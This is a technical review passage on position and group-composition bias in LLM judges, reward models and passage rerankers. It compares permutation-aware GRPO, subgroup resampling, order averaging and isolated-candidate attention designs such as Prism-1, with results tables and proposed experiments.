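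They measured how often the ranker's verdicts were consistent across the two orders on BIRD, a set of questions about databases:

| Training | Consistency |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.8% |
| GRPO without the consistency reward | 45.6% |
| GRPO with the consistency reward | 57.5% |

Adding the reward raised consistency by 11.9 points. Fresh candidate orders produced a much smaller change in the decision models, but the two measures differ, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

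The ranker was still far from order-invariant. The paper doesn't specify whether a pair counts as consistent if the ranker is wrong in both orders. If it does, swapping the candidates still changed the best version's ranking on 42.5% of pairs, and it changed the ranking on more than half of pairs for the version without the consistency reward.

The consistency reward also improved accuracy. On another set of pairs, the ranker chose the correct query 78.9% of the time with the reward and 76.1% without it. With a different base model, the figures were 76.9% and 74.2%. The benefit was smaller when the ranker selected from a larger pool of queries. The share of questions for which it selected a correct query rose from 70.8% to 71.5% with one base model and from 69.9% to 71.2% with the other.

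### Rewarding agreement

Zheng and colleagues train language models to judge pairs of answers and to answer multiple-choice questions. Their method, permutation-aware GRPO, starts by translating each verdict from a letter into the answer it refers to:

$$z = m_\tau(\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the letter the model chose, $\tau$ is the order of the candidates, and $z$ is the chosen answer. In the three-answer example, the letter B translates to answer 1. The translation is necessary because a model that chooses A in both orders of a pair chooses a different answer each time.

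The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{agree}}$$

plus small terms for length and format. For a pair, $r_{\text{correct}}$ is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. $r_{\text{agree}}$ is +1 if the verdicts in the two orders choose the same answer and −1 if they don't. The default value of $\lambda$ is 1. For questions with four options, a verdict earns the agreement reward if it matches the most common answer over all orders, provided that there is no tie for first place.

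Unlike the reward in R3-SQL, this one pays for agreement even when both verdicts are wrong. Without the terms for length and format, the rewards for a single verdict are:

| Verdict in the other order | R3-SQL, correct verdict | R3-SQL, wrong verdict | Zheng and colleagues, correct verdict | Zheng and colleagues, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

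R3-SQL always rewards a correct verdict more than a wrong one. Under the agreement reward, a correct verdict earns no more than a wrong one when the model's verdict on the other order was wrong. If $\lambda$ is 2, repeating that mistake earns +1 and correcting it earns −1.

The results on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, fit this analysis. As $\lambda$ increased from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, agreement between the two orders rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%. These differences are small, and agreement did not rise steadily on every test.

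### Comparing verdicts across orders

Zheng and colleagues also change how GRPO calculates its advantages, which determine whether training makes an output more or less likely. Standard GRPO compares each verdict with the others for the same prompt and treats each order of the candidates as a separate prompt.

Computing advantages separately for each order can prevent a strongly biased judge from learning. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot, and GRPO samples four verdicts in each order. All four verdicts are correct when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second, so the rewards within each order are identical. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

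Permutation-aware GRPO compares all eight verdicts with each other:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all orders of the same candidates. If a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The correct verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the judge more likely to pick the better answer when it comes first and less likely to pick the worse answer when that comes first.

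The researchers tested the two changes separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Agreement" in the table is the share of pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models.

| Training | MT-Bench, agreement | MT-Bench, right in both | RewardBench, agreement | RewardBench, right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 22.2% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
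| GRPO | 80.6% | 65.4% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| GRPO with agreement reward | 83.1% | 66.5% | 79.0% | 61.9% |
| GRPO with pooled advantages | 84.2% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| GRPO with both | 88.0% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 62.3% |

Standard GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. Part of its gain could come from the model learning to give a valid verdict at all. On JudgeBench, another set of comparisons, the untrained model was right 35.0% of the time, below the 50% it could get by guessing.

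The two changes together added 7.4 points of agreement on MT-Bench, 6.3 of which came from pairs that the judge got right in both orders. On RewardBench, they added 5.8 points, but only 0.8 came from pairs that the judge got right in both orders. The other 5.0 came from pairs that it now got wrong in both. The agreement reward allows this because it also rewards matching errors.

The full method improved less on standard GRPO for stronger models. The gain in self-agreement on MT-Bench was 7.4 points for the Llama model, 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 point for Qwen3-32B, whose judgments already agreed on 90.6% of pairs.

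### Balancing verdicts within a batch

*Writing-Zero* provides direct evidence that balanced training data is not enough to prevent position bias in a reward model. Jia and colleagues first trained their model on the 1,000 critiques from Claude, which included every pair in both orders and always favoured the better response. The trained model still gave higher scores to whichever response came second.

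The researchers then trained it with GRPO, again on pairs in both orders. Over time, the share of verdicts for the first slot moved towards 50%. The share in individual batches continued to fluctuate, so they added a weight that depends on the balance of verdicts in the current batch. For a correct verdict, the advantage becomes

$$A' = A \times \frac{\text{number of verdicts in the batch for the other slot}}{\text{half the batch size}}$$

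If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first slot, correct verdicts for that slot get a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and correct verdicts for the second slot get 60/50 = 1.2. Wrong verdicts keep their original advantages. The weighting visibly reduced the fluctuations, but the researchers show this only in a graph and do not report how much the flip rate changed.

A share close to 50% is weak evidence of order invariance, because opposite slot preferences for different kinds of prompt can cancel out. The weights would then all equal 1 and would not correct those preferences.

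The share of pairs in which a judge prefers the first response can vary between batches even without bias. If each batch contains 64 pairs, each in random order, a perfect judge's share will typically differ from 50% by about 6 points, because the better response will come first more often in some batches than in others. Only batches that contain both orders of every pair would remove this variation.

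The filtering of prompts during training could also have made slot preferences harder to correct. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled verdicts are right or all are wrong, so the method discards such prompts and samples others to fill the batch. If the model always picks the first slot for some pair, all its verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other, so the filter removes both versions. Late in training, the filter discarded more than 95% of prompts, and filling each batch took so much computation that the researchers had to stop early. They do not report how many of these prompts involved a slot preference. Pooling the verdicts from both orders before filtering would keep the pairs for which the model always picks the same slot.

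### Position-aware shuffling for document search

A similar problem arises in search engines, where a fast retrieval system produces a list of passages and a language model reorders them by relevance. The retrieval system usually places relevant passages near the top, so a language model trained on these lists can learn to favour early positions.

RankZephyr, an existing listwise reranker, trains on randomly shuffled lists. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more balanced procedure called position-aware augmentation, which shuffles the passages once, divides the list into groups and rotates the groups. With 20 passages in four groups of five, this produces four lists, and each passage appears once in each quarter of the list. Four random shuffles could place the same passage near the top every time.

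Their model, DebiasFirst, also changes the training loss. The researchers ran an existing model on many shuffled lists and counted how often it moved a passage from each input slot to each place in the ranking. The loss gives less weight to common movements and more to rare ones.

The experiment compared the models on ten search datasets, first with the passages in the retrieval system's order and then in random order. The score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top.

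| Model | Original order | Random order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained without shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 | −1.8 |
| RankZephyr, random shuffling | 51.1 | 49.8 | −1.3 |
| DebiasFirst, position-aware augmentation and weighted loss | 52.4 | 52.0 | −0.4 |

DebiasFirst's performance dropped much less than RankZephyr's when the input order changed. The weighted loss may explain some or all of the difference, so the result doesn't show which way of shuffling works better.

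Relying less on order also had a drawback. When the researchers moved a single relevant passage through the list, RankZephyr did better than DebiasFirst if the passage was in one of the first three slots. This matters in search, where the retrieval system's order contains useful information about relevance, but it shouldn't matter for reward models, where candidate order usually contains no information about quality.

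### Order effects that vary between questions

Shuffling removes the correlation between a candidate's slot and its label, so a model can't improve its predictions by favouring one slot. The model can still process the same candidates differently when their order changes, and the effect can vary from question to question.

The decision models show this pattern. When Liu and colleagues used PriDe to estimate and remove their baseline's average preference for each slot, the gap between average and worst-order accuracy grew from 10.4 to 12.5 points. The increase came mainly from three small datasets where the estimates were probably noisy. On MMLU, which had far more questions, the gap stayed almost the same (9.1 points before and 9.3 after). They conclude that most of the remaining sensitivity is specific to individual questions.

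Zheng and colleagues examined what remained after permutation-aware GRPO by separating two changes that normally happen together. When two answers swap places, the one that was Response A becomes Response B, so both its slot and its letter change. The researchers also tested swapping only the letters and swapping only the slots, with each answer keeping its letter. Agreement for the trained Llama model was:

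| Test | Swap both, as in training | Swap letters only | Swap slots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| RewardBench | 82.7% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| JudgeBench | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% |

On the first three tests, changing the slots flipped the model's verdict more often than changing the letters did. On JudgeBench, changing only the slots flipped the verdict on more than half the pairs, even though training had explicitly rewarded agreement between orders.

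On PreferenceBench, the model was much more consistent when slots and letters changed together than when only one changed. It was trained only on the combined swap, so it may have learned to be consistent under that swap without learning to ignore slots or letters in general. Developers who expect a reward model to encounter other layouts would need to vary letters and slots separately during training.

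## Training on subgroups resampled from annotated rankings

Shuffling changes the order of the candidates in a group but not which candidates are in it. A joint reward model trained only on shuffled groups of eight always scores two given candidates alongside the same six others, so it can still learn the group shortcut. Subgroup resampling draws smaller groups from each annotated ranking, which also changes the candidates that appear alongside those two.

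### How resampling works

Suppose annotators have ranked eight answers to a prompt, numbered from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). Creating a training input takes four steps:

1. Choose a group size at random, say four.
2. Choose that many answers at random, without looking at the ranking. Suppose the draw gives 2, 3, 6 and 7.
3. Keep the order from the full ranking, which is 2, 3, 6, 7. Answers that tied in the full ranking stay tied.
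4. Shuffle the answers and rewrite the label. If answers 6, 2, 7 and 3 become Responses A, B, C and D, the correct ranking is B, D, A, C.

Developers can create these inputs once and store them, or draw a new subgroup at every training step. Liu and colleagues describe the same choice for shuffling.

The way developers choose subgroup sizes affects how often each size appears in training. A ranking of eight answers has 247 subgroups of two or more, of which 182 have three, four or five answers and only one has all eight. Drawing uniformly from these subgroups gives the full group a 1 in 247 chance of being picked, while choosing the size first, with equal chances for each, raises that to 1 in 7.

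The second step matters because the ranking is noisy. Keeping only the top two answers makes a model underestimate the gap between them, and keeping only the first and last makes it overestimate the gap. For example, if candidates A, B and C have worths 4, 2 and 1, and only the first and last of each ranking are kept, the result is A over B in 4/21 of rankings and B over A in 2/35. A therefore wins 77% of the kept pairs of A and B, instead of 67%.

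Some methods select groups by score on purpose. *SPOGW* (2025), which trains models to generate workflows, forms many groups from one pool of scored workflows. It discards groups with nearly equal scores and trims the rest to make their scores more polarised. This selection gives a clearer training signal, but with noisy rankings it would exaggerate the differences between candidates.

### More inputs but no more judgments

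Eight ranked answers have 70 subgroups of four, and each subgroup can be ordered in 24 ways, which makes 1,680 different inputs. But the ranking contains only 28 pairwise labels. Each pair appears in 15 subgroups, and so in 360 inputs, always with the same label.

The number of possible inputs grows much faster than the number of labels:

| Answers in the ranking | Pairwise labels | Subgroups of two or more | Inputs, counting every order |
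|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 60 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 | 109,592 |
| 9 | 36 | 502 | 986,400 |

Sixty separately annotated groups of eight would also provide 1,680 pairwise labels, but those labels would come from 60 prompts and 60 rankings. Even the 28 labels from one group aren't independent, because the seven comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 21.

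Resampling therefore can't average out an annotator's mistakes. If an annotator ranks the best of eight answers last, 7 of the 28 pairwise labels are wrong, and a quarter of the labels are still wrong across all 70 subgroups of four.

A pointwise model trained on pairs gains nothing from resampling, because every pair appears equally often in the 70 subgroups and the average loss therefore equals the average over the original 28 pairs. Resampling adds new information only for a joint model, which scores the same pair alongside different candidates.

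*eTracer* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that match sentences in an answer to evidence in source documents. The researchers turned 490 annotated answers into 5,386 training examples by reordering the documents and filtering them by type. Some of the models they compared read only one pair of sentences at a time, so reordering gave those models the same pairs as before. Training them on the larger set did not improve their scores, and training stopped several epochs earlier.

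### Overfitting to repeated rankings

Repeating the same responses across training pairs can cause overfitting, as OpenAI found when it split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem and improved accuracy on held-out data. OpenAI also averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, so every prompt had the same weight. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

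Subgroup resampling can repeat answers far more often than splitting a ranking into pairs does. Each answer appears in 840 of the 1,680 inputs, so training on all of them would probably make a reward model memorise the ranking. Changing the other answers in the subgroup doesn't prevent this, because a model that has memorised answer 2 as a winner can rank it correctly in most subgroups. In the decision-model experiment, extra epochs lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets even with new candidate orders.

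Only part of OpenAI's solution carries over to joint models. InstructGPT's reward model scores each response once and uses that score in every pair. A joint model must process each subgroup separately because a response's score can depend on the others in the group. Developers can still put all the subgroups from one ranking into the same update, average their losses and limit the number of subgroups they draw. Ten random subgroups of four include about 91% of the pairs.

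### Why the order carries over but the score does not

Some training methods turn ranks into scores. Suppose the score falls in equal steps from 1 for the best answer to −1 for the worst. An answer with rank $r$ in a group of $K$ then gets

$$s = 1 - \frac{2(r-1)}{K-1}$$

The third-best of eight answers gets very different scores in different subgroups:

| Group | Rank of answer 3 | Score of answer 3 |
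|---|---|---|
| All eight answers | 3rd of 8 | 0.43 |
| 3, 5, 6, 8 | 1st of 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 8 | 2nd of 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3, 8 | 3rd of 4 | −0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3rd of 3 | −1 |

A pointwise model could cope with these labels. Because it can't see the group, the best it can do under squared error is to learn the average, which is 0.43 for random subgroups of any size. (Answer 3 beats five of its seven rivals, so on average it beats the same share of a random sample of them.)

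A joint model takes the whole group as input, so it would learn to score the same answer 1 in one subgroup and −0.33 in another. Recalculating the scores for each subgroup would therefore train the model to depend on the group, which resampling is meant to discourage. The scores of answers 3 and 4 differ by 0.29 in the full group but by 2 when they are the only candidates. Their order never reverses, so these labels are compatible with group-composition invariance but violate IIA.

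Each subgroup should therefore keep the order as its label. A pairwise loss only requires answer 3 to score higher than answer 4, whichever subgroup they appear in. The Plackett-Luce loss also uses only the order, and its probabilities for a subgroup are consistent with those for the full ranking.

Several published reward schemes have scores that depend on the group:

- **Wins minus losses.** Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, remove contradictory comparisons and then subtract each answer's losses from its wins. The third-best of eight gets 5 − 2 = 3, and so does the best of four. Dividing by the number of rivals gives 0.43 and 1, as in the table.
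- **A scale from 0 to 1.** Niu and colleagues give the best answer 1 and the worst 0, so the third-best of eight gets 0.71.
- **Expected wins.** Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, score a meme by how many others in its set it should beat, so adding a meme to the set raises every existing score.
- **A ranking of correct answers.** The method in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranks only the answers that pass a correctness check, so the size of the group depends on how many pass.

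These scores are meant as rewards for answers sampled together, where developers may want a relative score. They are unsuitable as fixed labels for an answer that will appear in many subgroups.

*Prioritizing the Best* ran its judges four times on the same eight answers to each of 500 prompts. The rewards had a variance of 0.016 when the judge ranked the answers jointly and 0.026 when it scored each answer alone. Joint ranking was more repeatable, but the groups never changed, so the test could not detect whether an answer's reward depended on the other answers in its group.

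### A passage ranker trained on resampled lists

The closest published match to subgroup resampling is in a search system, not a reward model. *GroupRank* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to read a group of passages together and score how useful each is for a query.

For each query, the researchers collected 50 passages and ranked them with two larger models, one that scored each passage alone and one that ranked all 50 together. They combined the two rankings, then drew lists of 5 to 20 passages that kept their order from the combined ranking. This cost about a tenth as much as using the larger models to judge every list separately.

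Lists of 10 or 20 passages made up 94% of the supervised training data and 81% of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers added lists of other lengths to keep the model from overfitting to a particular length.

The published algorithm draws passages by "interval sampling", which suggests that it picks them at intervals along the ranking. If so, neighbouring passages rarely appear in the same list, and the lists are easier to rank than randomly drawn ones.

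At inference, GroupRank splits 100 passages into groups, scores each group separately, then sorts all the passages by score. Long and colleagues tested group sizes from 1 to 20 on BRIGHT, a set of search tasks that require reasoning. NDCG@10 was 35.2 for groups of one and 38.0 for groups of 20, compared with 32.9 for the original search results.

A group of one was outside the training range, so the model could handle at least one unseen size. How well it did so is unclear from the lower score, because a group of one also leaves no other passages for comparison. The researchers did not test groups larger than 20.

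The model scored 52.3 on R2MED, a set of medical search tasks, with random groups, and 49.8 with groups of passages that had similar ranks in the original results. If each passage's score depended only on the query and the passage, the grouping would make no difference. The scores therefore still depended on the group, the order within it, or both, since random grouping also shuffles the passages.

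Long and colleagues suggest that a group of similar passages leads the model to exaggerate small differences. They reduce the problem by scoring the passages in several random groupings and averaging the scores. On BRIGHT, with a stronger search system, this raised NDCG@10 from 64.9 to 65.2, with little further benefit beyond four groupings.

Every trained version used resampled lists, so the experiment does not show how much resampling helped compared with training on lists of one size or on the same lists throughout.

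### Other models trained on groups

GRRM, a reward model for translation, is trained on small groups without resampling them. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (*GRRM*, 2026) generated two, three or four translations of each sentence, in the ratio 1:1:3, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each group as a whole. This avoids the question of whether an order inherited from a larger ranking is valid, but every group needs its own annotation.

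GRRM's training rewards the share of pairs it puts in the right order and how closely the gaps between its scores match the gaps between Gemini's. Only the ordering reward would carry over to resampled subgroups. Yang, Cheng and colleagues explain that joint scores have no absolute scale and that a judge can focus on small differences when the translations are similar. Gemini might therefore give two translations a wider gap if it scored them without a much worse one.

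Averaged over six external test sets, GRRM ranked 64.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.1% for a pointwise model trained on preferences from the same data. The advantage comes entirely from one difficult set, where GRRM scored 73.9% and the pointwise model 58.8%. On the other five, GRRM averaged 62.5% and the pointwise model 62.8%. The correct answer in the difficult set is always a human translation, so a model that recognised human translations would also score well on it.

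The tests used new mixtures of candidates, but each group had two to four translations, as in training. The training candidates came from one translation model, sometimes with a human reference, while most of the test candidates came from several systems. On the main human-rated sets, each group had to include the best-rated and worst-rated candidates, which makes these groups easier to rank than random ones. Yang, Cheng and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall for groups much larger than those in training.

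The Ranking RM from Niu and colleagues takes a fixed number of answers, $n$, and predicts their order. To rank a larger group, the researchers split it into subgroups of $n$ and rank each one separately. They then sort all the answers by correctness (if the task has verifiable answers), then by length and finally by rank within the subgroup.

Sorting by rank within a subgroup causes the target problem again. Suppose developers split eight answers at random into two groups of four. The best two answers have a 3 in 7 chance of ending up in the same group. If they do, the second-best answer gets rank 2, while the best answer in the other group gets rank 1 even though it is at best third overall. Sorting by correctness first reduces this problem for maths questions, because the ranks then matter only among answers with the same correctness and similar length.

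*LRanker* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for search and recommendations that compresses a pool of candidates into a summary and adds it to the model's input along with the query. The model turns this input into a vector and compares it with a separate vector for each candidate. During training, the researchers split the pool at random into several parts and summarize one part at each step. The label (the correct candidate) stays the same whichever part they summarize, so the model should learn to depend less on the particular summary.

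Feng and colleagues present the random split as a way to give the model diverse views, and explicitly do not claim that it yields an unbiased estimate or reduces variance. Their main ablations remove the summary, the averaging at test time and most of the fine-tuning, but not the random split.

When the pool grew from 6.8 million to 48 million candidates, LRanker's score fell by roughly 25%, while the score of Tiger, another recommendation system, fell by about 50%. Finding the correct item is harder in a larger pool, so some decline would occur even without group dependence. LRanker and Tiger also differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the random split.

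### An experiment that would isolate resampling

A search of preprints found no study of reward models that separates the effect of subgroup resampling from those of shuffling and extra data, although one may exist. Such an experiment could train the same joint model in four ways, starting from rankings of eight answers:

| Version | Inputs from each ranking, per epoch |
|---|---|
| Shuffled groups | The full group three times, in fresh orders |
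| Fixed subgroups | Six subgroups of four, the same in every epoch, in fresh orders |
| Resampled subgroups | Six subgroups of four, new in every epoch, in fresh orders |
| More rankings | Six subgroups of four, with newly annotated prompts in every epoch |

Six subgroups of four are enough to include every pair of the eight answers. Developers can divide the answers into four sets of two, then combine two sets at a time in all six ways. For the resampled version, they would divide the answers differently in each epoch. All four versions then process 24 answers per ranking in each epoch, and developers should average the loss over pairs so that full groups don't count for more.

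The most important comparison is between fixed and resampled subgroups. Both versions use the same labels, group size and amount of shuffling, and differ only in whether the other candidates grouped with each pair change between epochs. Comparing fixed subgroups with shuffled groups would show the effect of smaller groups. The version with more rankings would show how much better new judgments are than new combinations of old ones.

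Researchers would then measure accuracy, flip rates and reversals on new prompts, with repeated runs to estimate random variation. They should test groups of two, three, six and eight as well as four, and mixtures that were missing from training, such as one strong answer with three weak ones. If resampling reduces reversals only for groups of four, the model has probably learned to handle familiar groups without becoming invariant in general.

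The experiment would need many training runs, because variation between runs could hide an effect as small as that of fresh orders in the decision models. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the difference between the two versions' mean scores has a standard error of 1.2 points with three runs of each version and about 0.5 with twenty.

### Limits of inherited rankings

Resampling needs large annotated groups. Datasets with only two responses per prompt leave nothing to resample. Groups of four offer some variety, but each pair can be grouped with only two other responses.

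Resampling also can't add new answers. If all eight answers came from weak models, no subgroup shows how two strong answers compare. A language model that improves during training will produce answers unlike any in the original rankings.

Some methods add candidates from outside the annotated ranking. *RRM* (2024), a method for training robust reward models that is unrelated to the RRM-7B model, uses answers to other prompts. It adds four answers from two other examples to each annotated pair, which makes 45 possible combinations of a prompt and two answers. If neither answer was written for the prompt, the label is a tie. The added answers are off-topic, so these new comparisons don't help a model choose between two good answers to the same prompt.

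The inherited order may also differ from the one annotators would give if they saw only the subgroup. Most evidence that judgments change with the set comes from model judges, but the hiring decoys show how this could affect labels. If a decoy makes annotators rank A above B, every subgroup that contains both A and B inherits that mistake, even if it doesn't contain the decoy.

Sometimes the inherited order is better than a fresh judgment. In the prime-number example, annotators who see the factors of 2,047 in answer C will rank B above A. Subgroups without C keep this correct label, although annotators who saw only A and B might have missed A's error. The reward model has to learn to detect the error without seeing C, which is useful if it can do the arithmetic, but otherwise it may learn some unrelated feature of B.

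When direct verdicts on pairs form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them, so at least one label inherited from a ranking must contradict the direct verdict. The share of groups with a cycle is therefore a minimum for the share in which the two kinds of label disagree. In *Voting with the Graph*, language models judged every pair in groups of four answers, and their verdicts contained a cycle in 5.0% of groups for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute most cycles to random error, in which case the inherited label may be the more reliable one.

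Developers could check this by asking annotators to rank a sample of subgroups from scratch. They would also need similar annotators to rerank some full groups, because people often disagree even about the same list. If fresh rankings of subgroups differ from the inherited order no more often than repeated rankings of full groups differ from each other, the inherited labels are a reasonable substitute.

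## Experiments with models that cannot see order or rivals

A model trained on shuffled and resampled data can still use order and rivals if training doesn't fully remove its dependence on them. Developers can instead average the model's judgments over several orders, or design the model so that order and rivals can't affect a candidate's score. The best-controlled experiments on both approaches use decision models. The main evidence for the opposite view, that a model should read candidates together, comes from reward models.

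### Averaging over several orders

Order averaging needs no extra training. The developer:

1. draws several orders of the candidates at random
2. runs the model once on each order
3. matches each probability to the answer in that slot
4. averages the probabilities for each answer and picks the highest.

A pair has only two orders, so two passes make the verdict exactly order-invariant. ByteDance uses both orders when the reward model for Seed1.5-VL, its vision-language model, compares two answers.

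Longer lists have too many orders to run them all. Liu and colleagues applied averaging to the baseline from their shuffling experiment. Averaged over the seven datasets, the results were:

| Orders averaged | Average accuracy | Worst-order accuracy | Gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 57.5% | 10.4 points | 12.7% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 61.3% | 7.0 points | 8.8% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 63.5% | 5.0 points | 6.5% |
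| 8 | 68.7% | 65.1% | 3.5 points | 4.7% |

Each doubling of the number of passes removes about 30% of the remaining gap but also slows the model down. On MMLU-Pro, throughput fell from 42 questions a second with one pass to 9 with eight.

Eight passes do less for long lists. On MASSIVE, they left a gap of 0.1 points with 4 options and 2.8 points with 60.

With many options, averaging over rotations of the list works no better than averaging over random orders. On ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotations preserve some bias because the options keep the same neighbours. On four-option MMLU, four rotations did better, leaving 2.5 points against 4.3 for four random orders. But that test favours rotations, because the paper's rule for drawing test orders gives about a third of the questions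 orders that are all rotations of each other. For those questions, averaging over rotations gives the same answer for every test order.

Dividing out an estimated slot preference before averaging can backfire. It raised the gap from 3.9 to 11.7 points on MASSIVE, which had few questions for estimating the preference. Teng and colleagues tried the same correction on two other models, and it roughly doubled the share of answers that changed after a shuffle.

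A developer can get exact invariance from a small number of orders by first sorting the candidates and then deriving the orders from the sorted list. The verdict still depends on the sorting rule. When Teng and colleagues used a single pass and sorted options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of another's changed, with no change in accuracy.

Runoff, a method for decision models, first has the model judge each option alone by answering yes or no to whether it is correct. It keeps the options that together hold 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three, and averages the model's verdicts over rotations of this shortlist. The separate scores fix the starting order, so the answer doesn't depend on the order of the original list. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Runoff had a gap of 0.0 and an average accuracy of 68.5%, but it used 14 to 32 times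 as many tokens as the baseline.

### Isolating the candidates

Isolated-candidate attention removes order from the model's computation, so one pass is enough. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, candidate A has 20 and candidate B has 30:

1. The prompt takes positions 0 to 99.
2. Both candidates start at position 100. A takes positions 100 to 119 and B takes 100 to 129, whichever comes first in the list.
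3. Each token in A attends to the prompt and to earlier tokens in A. An attention mask blocks every token in B. The same rule applies to B, with A blocked.

The model's representation of A then depends only on the prompt and A.

Both parts are necessary. Without shared positions, the model could detect from the position numbers that B came second. Without the mask, B's tokens could attend to A's.

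Liu and colleagues call this tree attention. They trained a model with it on the same data as their baseline, and also applied it to the trained baseline without retraining. Another version encoded each option in a separate pass, without the question, then compared that encoding with one of the question.

| Model | Average accuracy, all seven datasets | Average accuracy, three unfamiliar datasets | Gap |
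|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 59.5% | 10.4 points |
| Isolated-candidate attention, trained | 67.9% | 59.0% | 0.0 points |
| Isolated-candidate attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 58.6% | 0.0 points |
| Options encoded apart from the question | 60.5% | 48.8% | 0.0 points |

Training with isolated-candidate attention therefore removed the whole gap without lowering average accuracy. The model was right in every tested order on 67.9% of questions, compared with 57.5% for the baseline. Accuracy fell slightly on some datasets, including MMLU-Pro (38.7% to 37.9%), and rose slightly on others, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

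The slowdown was modest. Each training step took about 1.2 times as long. At inference, the model answered a typical MMLU-Pro question in 39 milliseconds instead of 36, although documents of several thousand words took 598 milliseconds instead of 413.

Encoding the options separately from the question is much less accurate because the model cannot use the question when it processes an option. On questions with a negation, such as "which of these is not a mammal", that version scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. This result does not count against pointwise reward models, because they read the prompt together with the candidate.

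### Why order invariance is not enough

A model can isolate its candidates from one another and still fail a test that adds or replaces one. Liu and colleagues trained a decision model whose final token, placed after the longest option, attends to the question and every option. An option's score depends on how closely its vector points in the same direction as this token's.

Reordering the options doesn't change the final token, because attention adds up contributions from the options and a sum is the same in any order. Adding an option does change the final token.

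Suppose the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final token's vector is (0.8, 0.6). A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. Now suppose adding C to the group changes the final token's vector to (0.6, 0.8). A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8, although the vectors for A and B have not changed.

The gap of 0.0 in the previous table is therefore no evidence of group-composition invariance. Teng and colleagues tested two other order-invariant designs by adding options. Both give every option the same starting position and block direct attention between options:

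- **Set-Based Prompting** changes the mask and positions of an existing language model without any training. The tokens that produce the answer attend to all the options.
- **Set-LLM** fine-tunes the model and also lets the question's tokens attend to the options that follow. This opens a second path, because information from one option can reach another through the question.

Both designs had a flip rate of zero, and both changed their choice between the original options when an irrelevant one joined the list.

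### How Prism-1 scores an option

Prism-1, the decision model that Teng and colleagues released in October 2026, prevents both the order of the options and the presence of rivals from affecting an option's score. By their Proposition 2.4, the model is order-invariant and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) if each option's score depends only on the prompt and that option.

The shared context contains the situation, the question and a request to judge whether the following candidate is the correct answer. Each option follows in its own block, which starts at the same position and attends only to the context and itself. No token comes after the blocks, so no token attends to more than one option. The score is

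$$s(a) = \ln P(\text{yes} \mid x, a) - \ln P(\text{no} \mid x, a)$$

which the model computes at the option's last token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

This softmax gives the probability that each candidate is the correct one, treating the model's judgments as independent and given that exactly one candidate is correct. For example, if the model judges A correct with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5, the chance that only A is correct is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance that only B is correct is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A therefore gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The softmax gives the same result because the odds of "yes" are 4 for A and 1 for B, and 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.

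Each block produces exactly what the model would compute if it read the context followed by that candidate alone, so Prism-1 is a pointwise model that scores all its candidates in one pass. It processes the context once, and a developer who adds a candidate later only has to run the new block because the earlier scores remain valid.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, on 9,100 questions for one epoch. They compared Prism-1 with a standard design that lists the options under letters and uses the probability of each letter. They trained this baseline on the same questions, with each question's options in random order. They tested on five datasets with 2 to 20 options per question, covering topics such as bank customers' requests, newsgroup posts and web navigation.

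### Where shuffled training levels off

The experiment also gives a second measurement of how much training on shuffled lists reduces sensitivity to order. Before training, a single shuffle of the options changed 11.9% of Gemma's answers and 20.0% of Qwen's. After one epoch on shuffled lists, the rates were 7.1% and 7.4%, and after three epochs they were still 5.6% and 6.0%.

Most of the remaining sensitivity came from the options' positions rather than their letters. When the researchers moved the options but kept each one's letter the same, 8.4% of Gemma's answers and 6.8% of Qwen's changed even after training. The judges that Zheng and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning showed the same pattern on most of their tests.

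Prism-1 needed no shuffling. The order of the list has no effect on its computation, so there is nothing for shuffling to teach.

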